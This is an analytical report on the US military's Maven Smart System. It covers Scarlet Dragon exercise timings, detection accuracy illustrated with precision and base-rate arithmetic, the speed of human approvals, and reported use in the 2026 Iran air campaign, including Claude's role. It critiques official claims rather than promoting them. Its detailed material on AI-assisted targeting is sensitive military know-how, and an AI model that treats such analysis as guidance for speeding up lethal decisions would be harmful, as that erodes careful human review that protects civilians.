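Other figures from the early rounds add to the uncertainty. In October 2021 the corps and its partners searched 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia for simulated targets, using satellite images from NGA. Two bombs were to hit the chosen point, but bad weather stopped the live strikes. According to C4ISRNET's *Army's Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021), the corps's chief data officer said that the corps had cut the time for moving data from sensor to shooter by nearly 50 per cent since the first event. Officials withheld the actual time, but if her baseline was the same 743 minutes, it had fallen to a little over six hours.

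Later that month Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting, described a different result. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in a recent test, a job that had taken over 320 minutes took about one hour when algorithms showed analysts where to look. Instead of searching 700 square kilometres of imagery, an analyst could go straight to checking the computer's suggestions. O'Callaghan said the algorithms alone scored 44 per cent, people alone scored about 85 per cent, and people tipped off by the algorithms scored over 95 per cent.

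O'Callaghan's test is the best public evidence that MSS-style targeting can gain speed without losing accuracy, because it compares people with and without the machine and measures accuracy as well as time. It also shows how much the analysts contributed, since the algorithms did poorly alone. O'Callaghan did not give the number of images, or explain whether the scores measured how many of the real targets people found or what share of their findings were correct. The difference matters because a staff that marked every lorry as a launcher would find all the launchers but also report many false ones. The hour in the test was spent searching and checking, so a target pass of under a minute must either omit that work or do it about sixty times faster.

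### The January 2023 exercise and later rounds

The round of 23 January to 3 February 2023 was much larger. Central Command was the main participant, all the armed services took part, and officers from Canada, Britain and Australia observed. The staff at Fort Bragg sent targets to the software of an artillery brigade in the western United States, and the brigade fired live rockets. (The brigade was at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada according to Chabrier-Montijo, but in Utah according to DefenseScoop's photographs.) The staff also published a track through an air operations centre, and a B-52 bomber dropped live bombs on a range at Fort Bragg. By then a corps headquarters could direct both artillery and a heavy bomber from the same Workbench, at least against stationary targets.

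Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, the corps's commander, told DefenseScoop that the corps had exceeded its expectations for 70 per cent of its aims, and had either just met them or failed on the other 30 per cent. O'Callaghan acknowledged that some parts had failed and said that a round without failures would have been too easy. Neither of them said what the failures were. The exercise was classified, so the reporter did not see the systems, the scenario or the presentations, and relied on officials who were pleased with the result.

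Recent rounds of Scarlet Dragon have focused less on how quickly soldiers can pass a target. From 1 to 11 December 2025, the corps tested a single data layer to connect sensors, weapons and commanders, according to BizFayetteville (2025). Artillery crews practised loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft, driving it off and firing quickly, using target data from MSS. St Clair gives no times for these tasks. Sean Benson, the corps's senior imagery technician, told him that Scarlet Dragon is "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables", and that the corps will try any idea that sticks. This is a sensible way to develop software, but it makes the series a poor source of before-and-after measurements. The staff, networks, models and task all changed between rounds, and many of the soldiers had also practised.

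The next round, in the week of 30 March 2026, covered conditions the early tests had left out. Staff officers practised moving data while assuming that an enemy could trace their transmissions or cut their links, and kept several backup routes ready. Breaking Defense's *Army's Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026) reports that they found several faults in how data moved to and from TITAN, the Army's new ground station for intelligence. The officers could not discuss details, and the article gives no timings. A staff that passes a target in under a minute over a working network may need far longer when it has to switch to its third route.

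Supply reports start with small units and can be 18 to 24 hours old, and wrong, by the time they reach corps headquarters, Major Brandon Rose, an operations officer at the corps, told Breaking Defense. The recommender in Stanley's demonstration ranked weapons partly by fuel and munitions. If it relies on such reports, it can, within seconds, recommend a launcher that fired its last rocket the evening before. The corps is looking at secure devices that would let companies send their supply numbers directly into MSS.

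The round planned for September 2026 was to test a range of new technology, including defences against drones. More than 50 companies came to Fort Bragg in August for a preparatory conference on those defences (Hocson, 2026, *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners*). The corps also planned to take the series to Japan in 2026 as part of Yama Sakura, a yearly command-post exercise with the Japanese army.

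In Europe, NATO used its own version of MSS in two 2025 exercises, Steadfast Deterrence in May and Steadfast Duel in October, but appears not to have published any timings. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026) describes how the US Army's V Corps used the American version in a large simulation with allied partners in March 2026. The corps's operations sergeant major said that AI had made decisions faster and better, but the article gives no figures. Major Jeffrey Wilson, the corps's operations research officer, cautioned that a unit has to define its inputs, terms and instructions to match how it really works, or the outputs may be "inconsistent or not actionable". An exercise with a well-prepared staff will therefore tend to make the software look better than it would at a headquarters that has just been given access.

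### Twenty people and two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), by the Georgetown researcher Emelia Probasco, is the only detailed outside study of Scarlet Dragon that is public. It examines what it took to build MSS. Her team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The corps shared data from MSS and gave the researchers access under a formal agreement. The study does not attribute its quotations to named people. Most of it covers contracts, leadership and cooperation with companies, and its design suits those subjects. It is much weaker as a test of performance because the people who described the results had produced them.

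Probasco writes that the corps has shown it can match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps used roughly 20 people. The study covers this finding in a few sentences and does not define "match", which could mean the same number of targets in a day, the same time per target or the same area under watch.

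If the comparison is even roughly right, MSS saves a great deal of labour. But it compares an exercise in North Carolina with the 2003 invasion, in which staff had to deal with an enemy that moved and hid, aircraft in the same airspace, and cities full of people. The comparison also depends on who is counted. Probasco's team saw software company engineers sitting beside the soldiers, teaching them the system and noting what annoyed them. At least 21 companies worked on MSS, and other people had trained and tested the models beforehand. Presumably the 20 include few of these engineers and other workers. Some of the 2,000 may also have done work that the corps's small cell never had to do.

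It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from AI. Probasco points out that Army staffs who direct artillery do not have easy access to satellite images without MSS. Giving them the images would save time even without machine detections. Networks, satellites and guided weapons have also improved since 2003. A fair test would give two equally trained cells of 20 the same task, images and modern networks, give only one of them MSS, and measure both errors and time. O'Callaghan's test comes closest, but it covered only the search for targets.

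The comparison has become more widely known than its basis. In 2026 CSET, the Georgetown centre where Probasco works, repeated it in the opening paragraph of a new study of military software, writing that 20 people had accomplished what required 2,000 in 2003. That summary cited her earlier report and offered no new measurement. By then the claim was being used to argue for extending similar tools to ammunition supply and air planning.

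Other findings in Probasco's study are better evidence of whether soldiers think about what they accept. Some doubted at first that AI could help artillery. Later, operators switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped, and in one case they had developers improve a model that had become less accurate as the weather changed. These operators were experienced and had engineers close at hand. They show that people can reject a machine's output when they have the knowledge and the time, but the study can't show how common such people are among more than 100,000 account holders.

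### How many seconds a decision gets

The corps also runs exercises called "1,000 Decisions an hour". In the Field Artillery Association article, Chabrier-Montijo describes the one held in June 2023. Organisers fed analysts thousands of detections from a given area to put them under stress, while the algorithms processed areas in the Middle East, the Pacific and Europe. He calls the exercise a check on the corps's data readiness and does not report how many decisions anyone made. Probasco watched an exercise in the same month, possibly this one. She describes 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour as a goal that Army leaders hope to reach.

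The public accounts of the exercises do not support the belief that the Army already strikes 1,000 targets an hour. Readers could easily get that impression from an Army Times headline, which said small teams may be able to "probe" 1,000 targets an hour. The article's text accurately called the figure an "ultimate goal."

A senior targeting officer in the corps gave a more modest figure in Manson's February 2024 report for Bloomberg. He said he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Nobody appears to have timed him, so both rates are only his own estimate.

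The table turns the public rates into seconds, on the assumption that people work through the whole period without a break.

| Rate | Time for each | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 an hour | 120 seconds | One officer's estimate without Maven |
| 80 an hour | 45 seconds | The same officer's estimate with Maven |
| 1,000 an hour, one after another | 3.6 seconds | Army goal |
| 1,000 an hour, shared equally by 20 people | 72 seconds | The same goal, with a cell of the size Probasco describes |
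| 1,500 in 24 hours | 57.6 seconds | Stated need for a war in Europe |
| 5,000 in 24 hours | 17.3 seconds | Manson's figure for MSS with language models |

After Dynamic Front 26, an exercise for US and NATO artillery in February 2026, Brigadier General Steven Carpenter said that the Army must be able to develop, track and pass at least 1,500 targets a day, according to Military Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026). A colonel at the same briefing called this "beyond the human scope" and said that the answer was AI and automation. Neither officer is quoted as mentioning Maven, and both were describing a future need. In an interview summarised by GZERO Media (2026), Manson said that MSS could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. "Process" could cover anything from sorting detections to preparing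 files for approval.

Whether any of these rates is alarming depends on what each decision involves. Forty-five seconds is enough to confirm from a clear photograph that a lorry carries launch tubes, but far too little to find out whether a family is sheltering in the barn behind it, unless someone has already checked and attached the answer. The officer in Kraus's review, apparently the same man, described agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media, he had begun as a sceptic and could see little of why the machine had flagged each item. He may have been confirming labels for others to check, which is routine, or approving attacks, which is what the critics describe. Neither summary makes clear which it was, and both rest on Manson's reporting, so they are not independent accounts.

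The average of 72 seconds for the goal of 1,000 is also generous, because it assumes that only one of the 20 people looks at each case. If an analyst, a lawyer and an approving officer must each review every case, they have an average of 24 seconds each. If a single commander has to approve all 1,000 in the hour, the average is 3.6 seconds per case, however many people help.

Probasco's definition eases the time pressure considerably, because she counts both "choosing and dismissing targets" as decisions. If the cell dismissed 950 of the 1,000 detections at five seconds each, since most were plainly farm machinery or duplicates, that would take 4,750 seconds. The remaining 67,250 seconds would allow more than 22 minutes of staff time for each of the 50 serious cases, and the commander would have 72 seconds for each approval. A rate of 1,000 decisions an hour could then be compatible with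 careful work by the staff, though the commander's approvals would still be rather quick. A cell that chose 500 targets and dismissed 500 could report the same rate, but it would have only about two and a third minutes of staff time for each target it chose.

None of the hourly rates comes with the number or type of errors. A staff that makes 1,000 decisions an hour and gets 99% of them right makes ten mistakes an hour. If it dismisses a real launcher, the launcher may fire on friendly troops, and if it chooses a bus as a target and nobody catches the mistake later, the passengers may die.

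The timings also rarely account for civilians. Crews fire on ranges that the military keeps clear of people, and the published accounts of Scarlet Dragon do not describe staff having to stop because a child came into view, though some scenarios may include simulated civilians. The two-hour review of sensitive targets is the only published timing for a process meant partly to consider harm to civilians, and nobody has reported what the reviewers decided.

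The Army probably has better evidence than it has released. Chabrier-Montijo writes that the Army Research Laboratory and NGA record the results of the "1,000 Decisions" exercises to improve later models. If the two organizations know what each image actually contained, they could calculate how often analysts accepted false detections and whether that rate rose over the hour.

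## How accurate the machine detections are

Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identify a tank about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's algorithms do so closer to 60 per cent of the time, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a podcast about Katrina Manson's reporting. Experts told Manson that the algorithms' figure could fall as low as 30 per cent when the image contained snow or cloud, or when the algorithms were searching for a new type of object. News outlets have often repeated these numbers, which are now almost three years old. The podcast does not explain who ran the test, how many images it used or what counted as a correct identification.

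The most serious gap is that "60 per cent" is ambiguous. It could mean that the algorithms found 60 of every 100 tanks, in which case the staff never hears about the other 40. It could also mean that 60 of every 100 objects the algorithms labelled as tanks were tanks, in which case the other 40, perhaps tractors, appear on the map as tanks.

### How testers score a detector

Testers compare a detector's output with labels that people have already put on the same images. A box labelled "launcher" on a real launcher is a true positive. The same box on anything else is a false positive, and a launcher without a box is a false negative. Recall is the share of the real launchers that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its launcher boxes that are right.

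Developers usually have to accept more false detections if they want the detector to miss fewer targets. A box appears on screen only when a detection's confidence score reaches a set threshold. If developers lower the threshold, the detector finds more launchers but also mistakes more lorries for launchers.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Maven. Suppose a set of images shows 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. The detector has a recall of 90 per cent, so it finds 90 launchers and misses 10. Its false-positive rate is 1 per cent, so it also wrongly marks 99 of the 9,900 other objects. Analysts therefore see 189 marked objects, of which 90 are launchers, so the precision is about 48 per cent.

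An overall accuracy figure would hide this. The detector sorts 9,891 of the 10,000 objects correctly, or 98.9 per cent. A broken detector that never marked anything would do slightly better, at 99 per cent, because 9,900 of the objects aren't launchers.

Precision also depends on how common launchers are. If p is the share of objects that are launchers, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). In the table, the detector stays the same and only the number of launchers varies.

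| Launchers among 10,000 objects | Launchers found | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.9 on average | about 100 | 0.9% |

Because of this base-rate effect, results from exercises are hard to carry over to a war. A training range full of dummy launchers makes the detector look more precise than it would be where launchers are rare. Precision may also fall during a campaign, as the enemy loses launchers or hides them while the number of lorries stays about the same. To keep 90 per cent precision with only 10 launchers left, the detector could wrongly mark only one of the other 9,990 objects, a false-positive rate about a hundred times lower than the one assumed here.

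### What the public figures measure

Accounts of Maven's first trials differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, put the accuracy at about 80 per cent a week after the algorithms' combat debut in December 2017. According to Kraus's summary of Manson's book, which covers the same period, more than half of the detections were wrong even after special operators in Somalia had started to find the software useful. Both figures could be true, since the detector in the worked example is 98.9 per cent accurate and more than half of its boxes are wrong. The book's figure is one of the few that clearly describe precision.

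People working alone in Colonel O'Callaghan's 2021 test scored almost the same as the soldiers in Bloomberg's report, so the two sets of figures may have a common origin. If the tests were alike, the algorithms improved from 44 to about 60 per cent in a little over two years, but nobody has published enough about either test to confirm that the tests were alike.

A model's accuracy can fall sharply when it is used in a new place. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the figure there was 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine, she said, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent until the developers retrained the algorithms. The algorithms had failed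 to recognise tanks and objects in snow, and they could not pick out tanks whose turrets had been blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage.

The review also reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. Precision cannot be calculated from this figure because the number of correct detections is missing, but the figure does give an idea of the workload. At the same rate, the 7,200 square kilometres that the 18th Airborne Corps searched in its October 2021 exercise would yield 72,000 false detections. An analyst who rejected each of them in five seconds would need 100 hours. Presumably staff filter the detections by type and place before anyone looks at them, and farmland far from the front may produce fewer false detections.

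None of this settles whether the algorithms are worse than people. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team struggled with that question partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, since an algorithm can search far more territory than people can and leave them to check what it finds. This is a good argument for satellite images that nobody would otherwise have looked at. Finding 60 per cent of the tanks in them is a large gain, provided the analysts have time for the false alarms. The argument is much weaker when the detector replaces an analyst who would have watched the video anyway.

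More recent evidence is mostly descriptive. CSIS wrote in 2026 that the performance of MSS had, by all accounts, improved dramatically, but gave no accuracy figures for its detections. NGA says on its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven can tell "an object from a non-object" with high accuracy. That is easier than telling one kind of object from another, such as a launcher from a lorry.

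Manson reports that in 2023 the Pentagon began a big effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train models on them. By the summer of 2025, officials could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that a model could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, according to Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*. Yet Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous amount of data.

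SCSP, a Washington group that promotes the use of AI in national security, takes the opposite view. Its *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) describes computer vision as mature and blames intelligence and defence organisations for failing to adopt it. But SCSP is writing about two functions, detecting changes in a familiar area and tracking objects over time. A model can reliably detect that six vehicles have arrived at a barracks without identifying them. SCSP may be right about those functions, and Manson may also be right that recognising a particular kind of ship through a wet lens is still difficult.

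### Bad weather and operators who switched off the software

Most of Maven's early training examples came from drones over the Middle East, so it learned what vehicles look like on sand. Snow covers part of a tank's outline and changes how it stands out from the ground, and the model lacks a soldier's general concept of a tank. Cloud can hide the vehicle from an ordinary camera. Radar works through cloud, and an NGA official told Bloomberg that Maven also uses radar and infrared images, so the loss of accuracy probably depends a good deal on the sensor. It is unclear from the podcast which sensors the 30 per cent figure covers.

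Some of the drone boats for which the Pentagon wants these detection models have only one camera, and spray on the lens sometimes made the algorithm lose the vessel it was tracking, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. A boat with several lenses would track more reliably in these conditions, an improvement that retraining the model could not match.

Maven's first operators, in Somalia, disconnected it for reasons that an accuracy score might not have captured. The algorithms assessed each frame of video separately, so the box around an object vanished whenever the model missed that object in one frame. The flickering distracted the analysts, and the software was also picking up everything. In Afghanistan the following year, the algorithms mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

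Because detections flicker, a model's measured recall also depends on the unit testers count. Suppose a man is in view for ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second, and the model detects him in 180 of the 300 frames, so that an analyst sees the box around him keep going on and off. The model's recall is 60 per cent if testers count frames and 100 per cent if they count people.

Maven's team sent someone who understood drone analysis to work beside the operators in Somalia and adjust the display. One choice was whether to mark a detected person with an outline or with a solid blob, which could cover a weapon on the person's shoulder. The operators slowly began to use the software again, and during a live raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

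Probasco found that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps later switched off algorithms, or had developers improve them, when accuracy dropped. This is only partly reassuring. Operators can easily notice false positives, especially obvious ones such as a cloud labeled as a school bus, but they have much more trouble noticing false negatives, because nothing on the screen marks a launcher that the model missed. A unit could therefore come to trust a detector that rarely raises a false alarm but misses half the launchers.

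A missed detection can also matter for civilians. As American forces were about to launch a drone strike in Afghanistan, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), an interview with Manson, describes the same incident with a farmer instead of a shepherd.

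The case suggests that a force should use different thresholds for different purposes. A low threshold makes sense when the software searches for bystanders, because a false alarm may only delay a strike, whereas a false alarm in a search for targets can kill someone if nobody catches it. One case can't show how often Maven would have raised false alarms on similar videos.

### How labels and corrections feed retraining

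More accurate detection models need better training images, and Maven had few in 2017. Its team found several years of old drone footage in cupboards but could not use it with current systems. Volunteers from the military services labelled new images inconsistently, and some grew so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. Maven then tried a series of labelling companies, with mixed success. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Manson told The Wire China that NGA has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

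People draw boxes on images and name what is inside them, and developers train a model on most of those images. They test it on the rest, since a model may do well on images it has already seen but poorly on new ones. A unit then uses the model, its analysts accept or reject detections, and the developers add those decisions to the next round of training. The 18th Airborne Corps ran this as a 90-day cycle timed to its exercises, where, according to the Field Artillery Association article, it tested new models separately on each class of equipment. A good average across classes can hide the fact that a model recognises ships well but launchers badly.

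Analysts' corrections have two weaknesses as training data. First, rejecting a box identifies a false positive but doesn't identify objects the model missed. Unless analysts also search some images from scratch and mark those objects, the model's precision will tend to improve more than its recall. Second, a hurried analyst may accept a lorry as a launcher. The lorry then enters the training data as a confirmed launcher, and the next model may make the same mistake with more confidence.

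After the algorithms' scores fell in Ukraine, American staff gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and pressed Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other suppliers to retrain their algorithms overnight. Scores began to recover, though Manson stresses that this took time. The team kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine. A model trained on images of tanks in a column on a road may still do poorly with a single tank under trees, so better scores on one set of images may not carry over to another.

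Models can also become less accurate without anyone changing them, which Manson calls algorithmic drift. This usually happens because new images stop resembling the training images, for example when crews weld cages onto their tanks as protection from drones. The staff can detect drift only by testing the model again on recent images, so during a war they have to find people to label those images.

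Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven, concluded from this that only real use would improve the systems and teach soldiers when to trust them. Manson (2026) writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that he therefore pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in live wars. Experience in the Philippines and Ukraine partly supports him, since no number of desert images could have prepared the models for jungle or snow. But a unit can collect the same corrections without using the models for strikes, which keeps people on the ground safe from early mistakes. Manson told Texas Public Radio that the first algorithms ran alongside operations and did not feed directly into them.

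NGA has since set up a more formal check, which began as a pilot scheme to accredit computer-vision models (DefenseScoop, 2024). Whitworth, then the agency's director, said the scheme would manage risk and identify areas for improvement. The agency wrote evaluation criteria and a standard model card, a document that typically records what a model is for, what data it learned from and how it scored. By 2025 it had accredited two models, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the agency was inviting companies to put their models through a 90-day process.

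Accreditation could answer many of the questions that Bloomberg's figures leave open, at least for officials who can read the cards. But a 90-day review is too slow for models that developers retrain overnight. MSS went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in the first ten months of the war in Ukraine, about one every six days, though probably not every round changed a detection model. NGA would have to decide whether a retrained model keeps its accreditation. Results from summer images would also be a poor guide to accuracy in January.

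### Why a correct label is not enough

Even a perfect detector would leave most of the targeting decision still to be made. The law of war allows an attack on an object only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A label describes what the object looks like, which is mainly evidence of its nature. That is much of what a reviewer needs to know about a rocket launcher but very little of what they need to know about a pickup truck, which gets the same label whether it carries fighters or farm produce.

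The label "person" is even less informative, because it does not distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or a soldier who is fighting from one who is wounded or surrendering. A label can also remain correct after an object stops being a useful target. "Tank" is still a correct label for the tanks in Ukraine that had lost their turrets, but attacking one would usually waste a missile and endanger anyone nearby for no military gain.

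A correctly labelled detection may still have the wrong position. "You can detect all you want," Whitworth said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, but without a precise location "you have a problem". Even if a model draws a perfect box around a launcher in an image, software still has to convert that box into coordinates on the ground. In the orchard case, an error of 150 metres would put the missile on the clinic.

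MSS is supposed to reduce such errors by combining sources. In the worked example, suppose a second model examines radar images of the same 10,000 objects, also with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and the staff considers only objects that both models mark. If the two models make their mistakes independently, both mark 81 of the 100 launchers and about one object that is not a launcher. Precision rises from 48 to nearly 99 per cent, but the staff misses nine more launchers.

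A lorry carrying long metal pipes might look like a launcher on both camera and radar. If the second model repeats half of the first model's 99 false detections, the staff is left with 81 real launchers and about 50 false ones, and precision is only 62 per cent. If it repeats all 99, precision falls to 45 per cent, slightly worse than with one model, because the second model has removed nine real launchers and no false ones.

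In practice, separate sources often make the same error. A well-made decoy can fool both cameras and radar because it imitates a launcher's shape and its radar return. Two models may have learned the same mistakes from one contractor's labels, and two reports may describe the same drone image in different words. An intercepted radio call in which a crew reports that it is ready to fire is better confirmation than a second picture, because a lorry carrying pipes could look like a launcher in both pictures but would not produce the call. Central Command's 179 data sources give its analysts many chances to find such evidence, but the count does not measure how many of the sources would be wrong together.

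## What officials and reporters say about use in combat

American staff used MSS to help Ukraine before Central Command relied on it in its own combat operations. From 2022, they combined it with satellite intelligence to locate Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukrainian forces, Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024. Ukrainians fired the weapons and presumably made most of the decisions between receiving a location and shooting at it. The war in Ukraine therefore provides evidence about how MSS is used to find targets, but little about how it is used to approve them.

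Central Command moved MSS from exercises to combat soon after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. In February 2024 the command told Bloomberg that Maven had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. It had also used the software to locate rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, some of which American forces then destroyed.

Narrowing down targets is a step between finding an object and approving an attack on it. Central Command does not appear to have disclosed how often a model detected the target first, or how many candidates the staff rejected. Computer vision probably mattered most in Yemen and at sea, because launchers and boats move and the staff needs a recent sighting. By September 2024 the command had about 13,000 MSS accounts, but only about 2,500 people logged in at least a few times a week.

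Accounts of other operations are less specific. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, credited Maven with a part in the "ultimate interdiction" of more than three dozen suspicious vessels, which can mean boarding them as well as sinking them. After the raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in early 2026, reporters wrote that the military had used Claude. CSIS notes that the military used Claude through an unspecified Palantir system, which may or may not have been MSS.

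### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026 with an American and Israeli air campaign. The Pentagon named its part Operation Epic Fury. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003. On 8 April the White House put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Arms Control Association reported that the White House claimed all were legitimate military targets, although news media documented destroyed civilian buildings.

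Officials have been less exact about what MSS contributed. Cooper said on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and that such tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, according to RTÉ. He named no product in the remarks RTÉ quoted. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference that the operation had "leveraged" MSS for strike missions "across the entire battle space, 13,000 targets in 38 days", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

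Stanley made the broadest claim of any named official, but "leveraged" could describe very different uses. A staff might use MSS to find a missile launcher nobody knew about, to move a long-known barracks up the target list, or to check which bomber had enough fuel to reach it. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war. The Pentagon and Palantir also declined to comment on Maven's performance for an article that Al-Monitor (2026) published.

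Brian Hudson made a stronger claim in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus. He wrote that Maven supported "almost all" of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and linked the figure to a Reuters story of 20 March, when the campaign was about three weeks old. CSIS estimated that the pace then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor. At that pace the military would have hit another 5,100 to 8,500 targets by the time of the White House count, so the total on 20 March was probably between 4,500 and 8,000, and the Reuters story cannot have been the source of the 13,500 figure. Hudson may still be right, since his claim fits Stanley's, but no named official appears to have said "almost all". The two totals may also count different things, because one target can take several strikes.

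People used MSS much more during the war, according to Pentagon figures. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next and unclassified use by 38 per cent. Peak daily use of language models rose about 45-fold, to roughly 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). Like the counts of account holders, these figures do not separate targeting from supply work.

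### Processed, approved and struck

An unnamed NGA official described a tenfold gain from computer vision and a further fivefold gain from language models to Manson. These gains correspond to fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, about 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once language models were added. The figures count targets put through the system, not those that commanders approve or weapons hit.

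CSIS confuses processing targets with striking them when it calls the first day in Iran "a tenfold increase over what was possible in the pre-MSS era". The official's tenfold ratio was for processing targets with computer vision. A tenfold increase in strikes also fits badly with Cooper's comparison. If the assault on Iran was nearly double the scale of the one in 2003, American forces managed more than half as much 23 years ago without MSS. Cooper may have been counting aircraft or bombs instead of targets, so his comparison does not refute CSIS outright, but it suggests that MSS saved staff work far more than it raised the number of targets the military could hit.

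Stanley said in a court declaration in June 2026 that American forces had used over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. Air Force Times takes those 96 hours to be the first four days of the war.

| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 a day | Targets processed before computer vision | Unnamed NGA official |
| About 1,000 a day | Targets processed with computer vision | The same official |
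| 5,000 a day | Targets processed with language models as well | The same official |
| 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck in Iran | Central Command, through Bloomberg |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets struck in Iran | Stanley |
| 300 to 500 a day | Targets struck after three weeks | CSIS, cited by Al-Monitor |
| About 340 a day | Average struck over 38 days | Calculated from the White House total |

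The table has no row for approvals because nobody has published a figure for them. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long an officer had for each decision, since targets could have been approved well before they were struck. A commander could have approved a headquarters building in January and had it bombed on 28 February. For a launcher found that morning, the whole procedure from detection to approval would have had to take place the same day.

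The strike rate also fell quickly. If forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day and 2,000 in the first four days, they averaged about 330 a day over the next three, close to the average for the whole campaign. The rate would fall this way if the first day used up a list of targets that staff had prepared beforehand. Surprise, rested crews and missiles already in position would have a similar effect, so we can't tell from the figures alone why the rate fell.

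Several reports describe target lists prepared before a war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* refers to thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists before a possible war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) says that a commander usually asks for options and intelligence staff build the databases those options depend on. It adds that people selected all the targets, in line with Pentagon policy.

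None of these accounts gives the number of first-day targets that came from the old lists. Most probably did, since barracks, radar sites and headquarters stay where they are. If so, MSS contributed to the opening day mainly by helping staff sort, update and assign targets they already had, more than by discovering 1,000 targets.

Old target lists still need to be checked again, and Newser, summarising Semafor, mentions a recheck in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare each of 1,000 sites with a recent image, the recheck would take 500 working hours, or about 21 people working 12-hour shifts for two days. It may take much longer, especially if the staff has to order new images, but a large headquarters could plausibly do it if its commanders allowed the time. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026)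 summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September, which found that commanders had allowed very little time. The order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and staff used Maven to condense hours of building and vetting target lists into minutes.

Speed did not bring the victory some leaders expected. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials also said the systems had largely worked as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

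### Claude, Grok and the change of suppliers

In the first week of the war, reporters named Claude as the language model in use. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Only hours earlier, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The Washington Post reported that MSS, which incorporated Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a summary by Hvylya.

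Later accounts exaggerated Claude's role. The Decoder wrote that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one". American forces struck that many targets, but Claude would have suggested that many only if it had proposed every one, including sites that analysts had listed years before. Newswav more carefully describes Claude as a tool that works within Maven to identify points of interest and does not explicitly create targets. "Target identification" might mean only searching an existing list for the radar stations to hit first.

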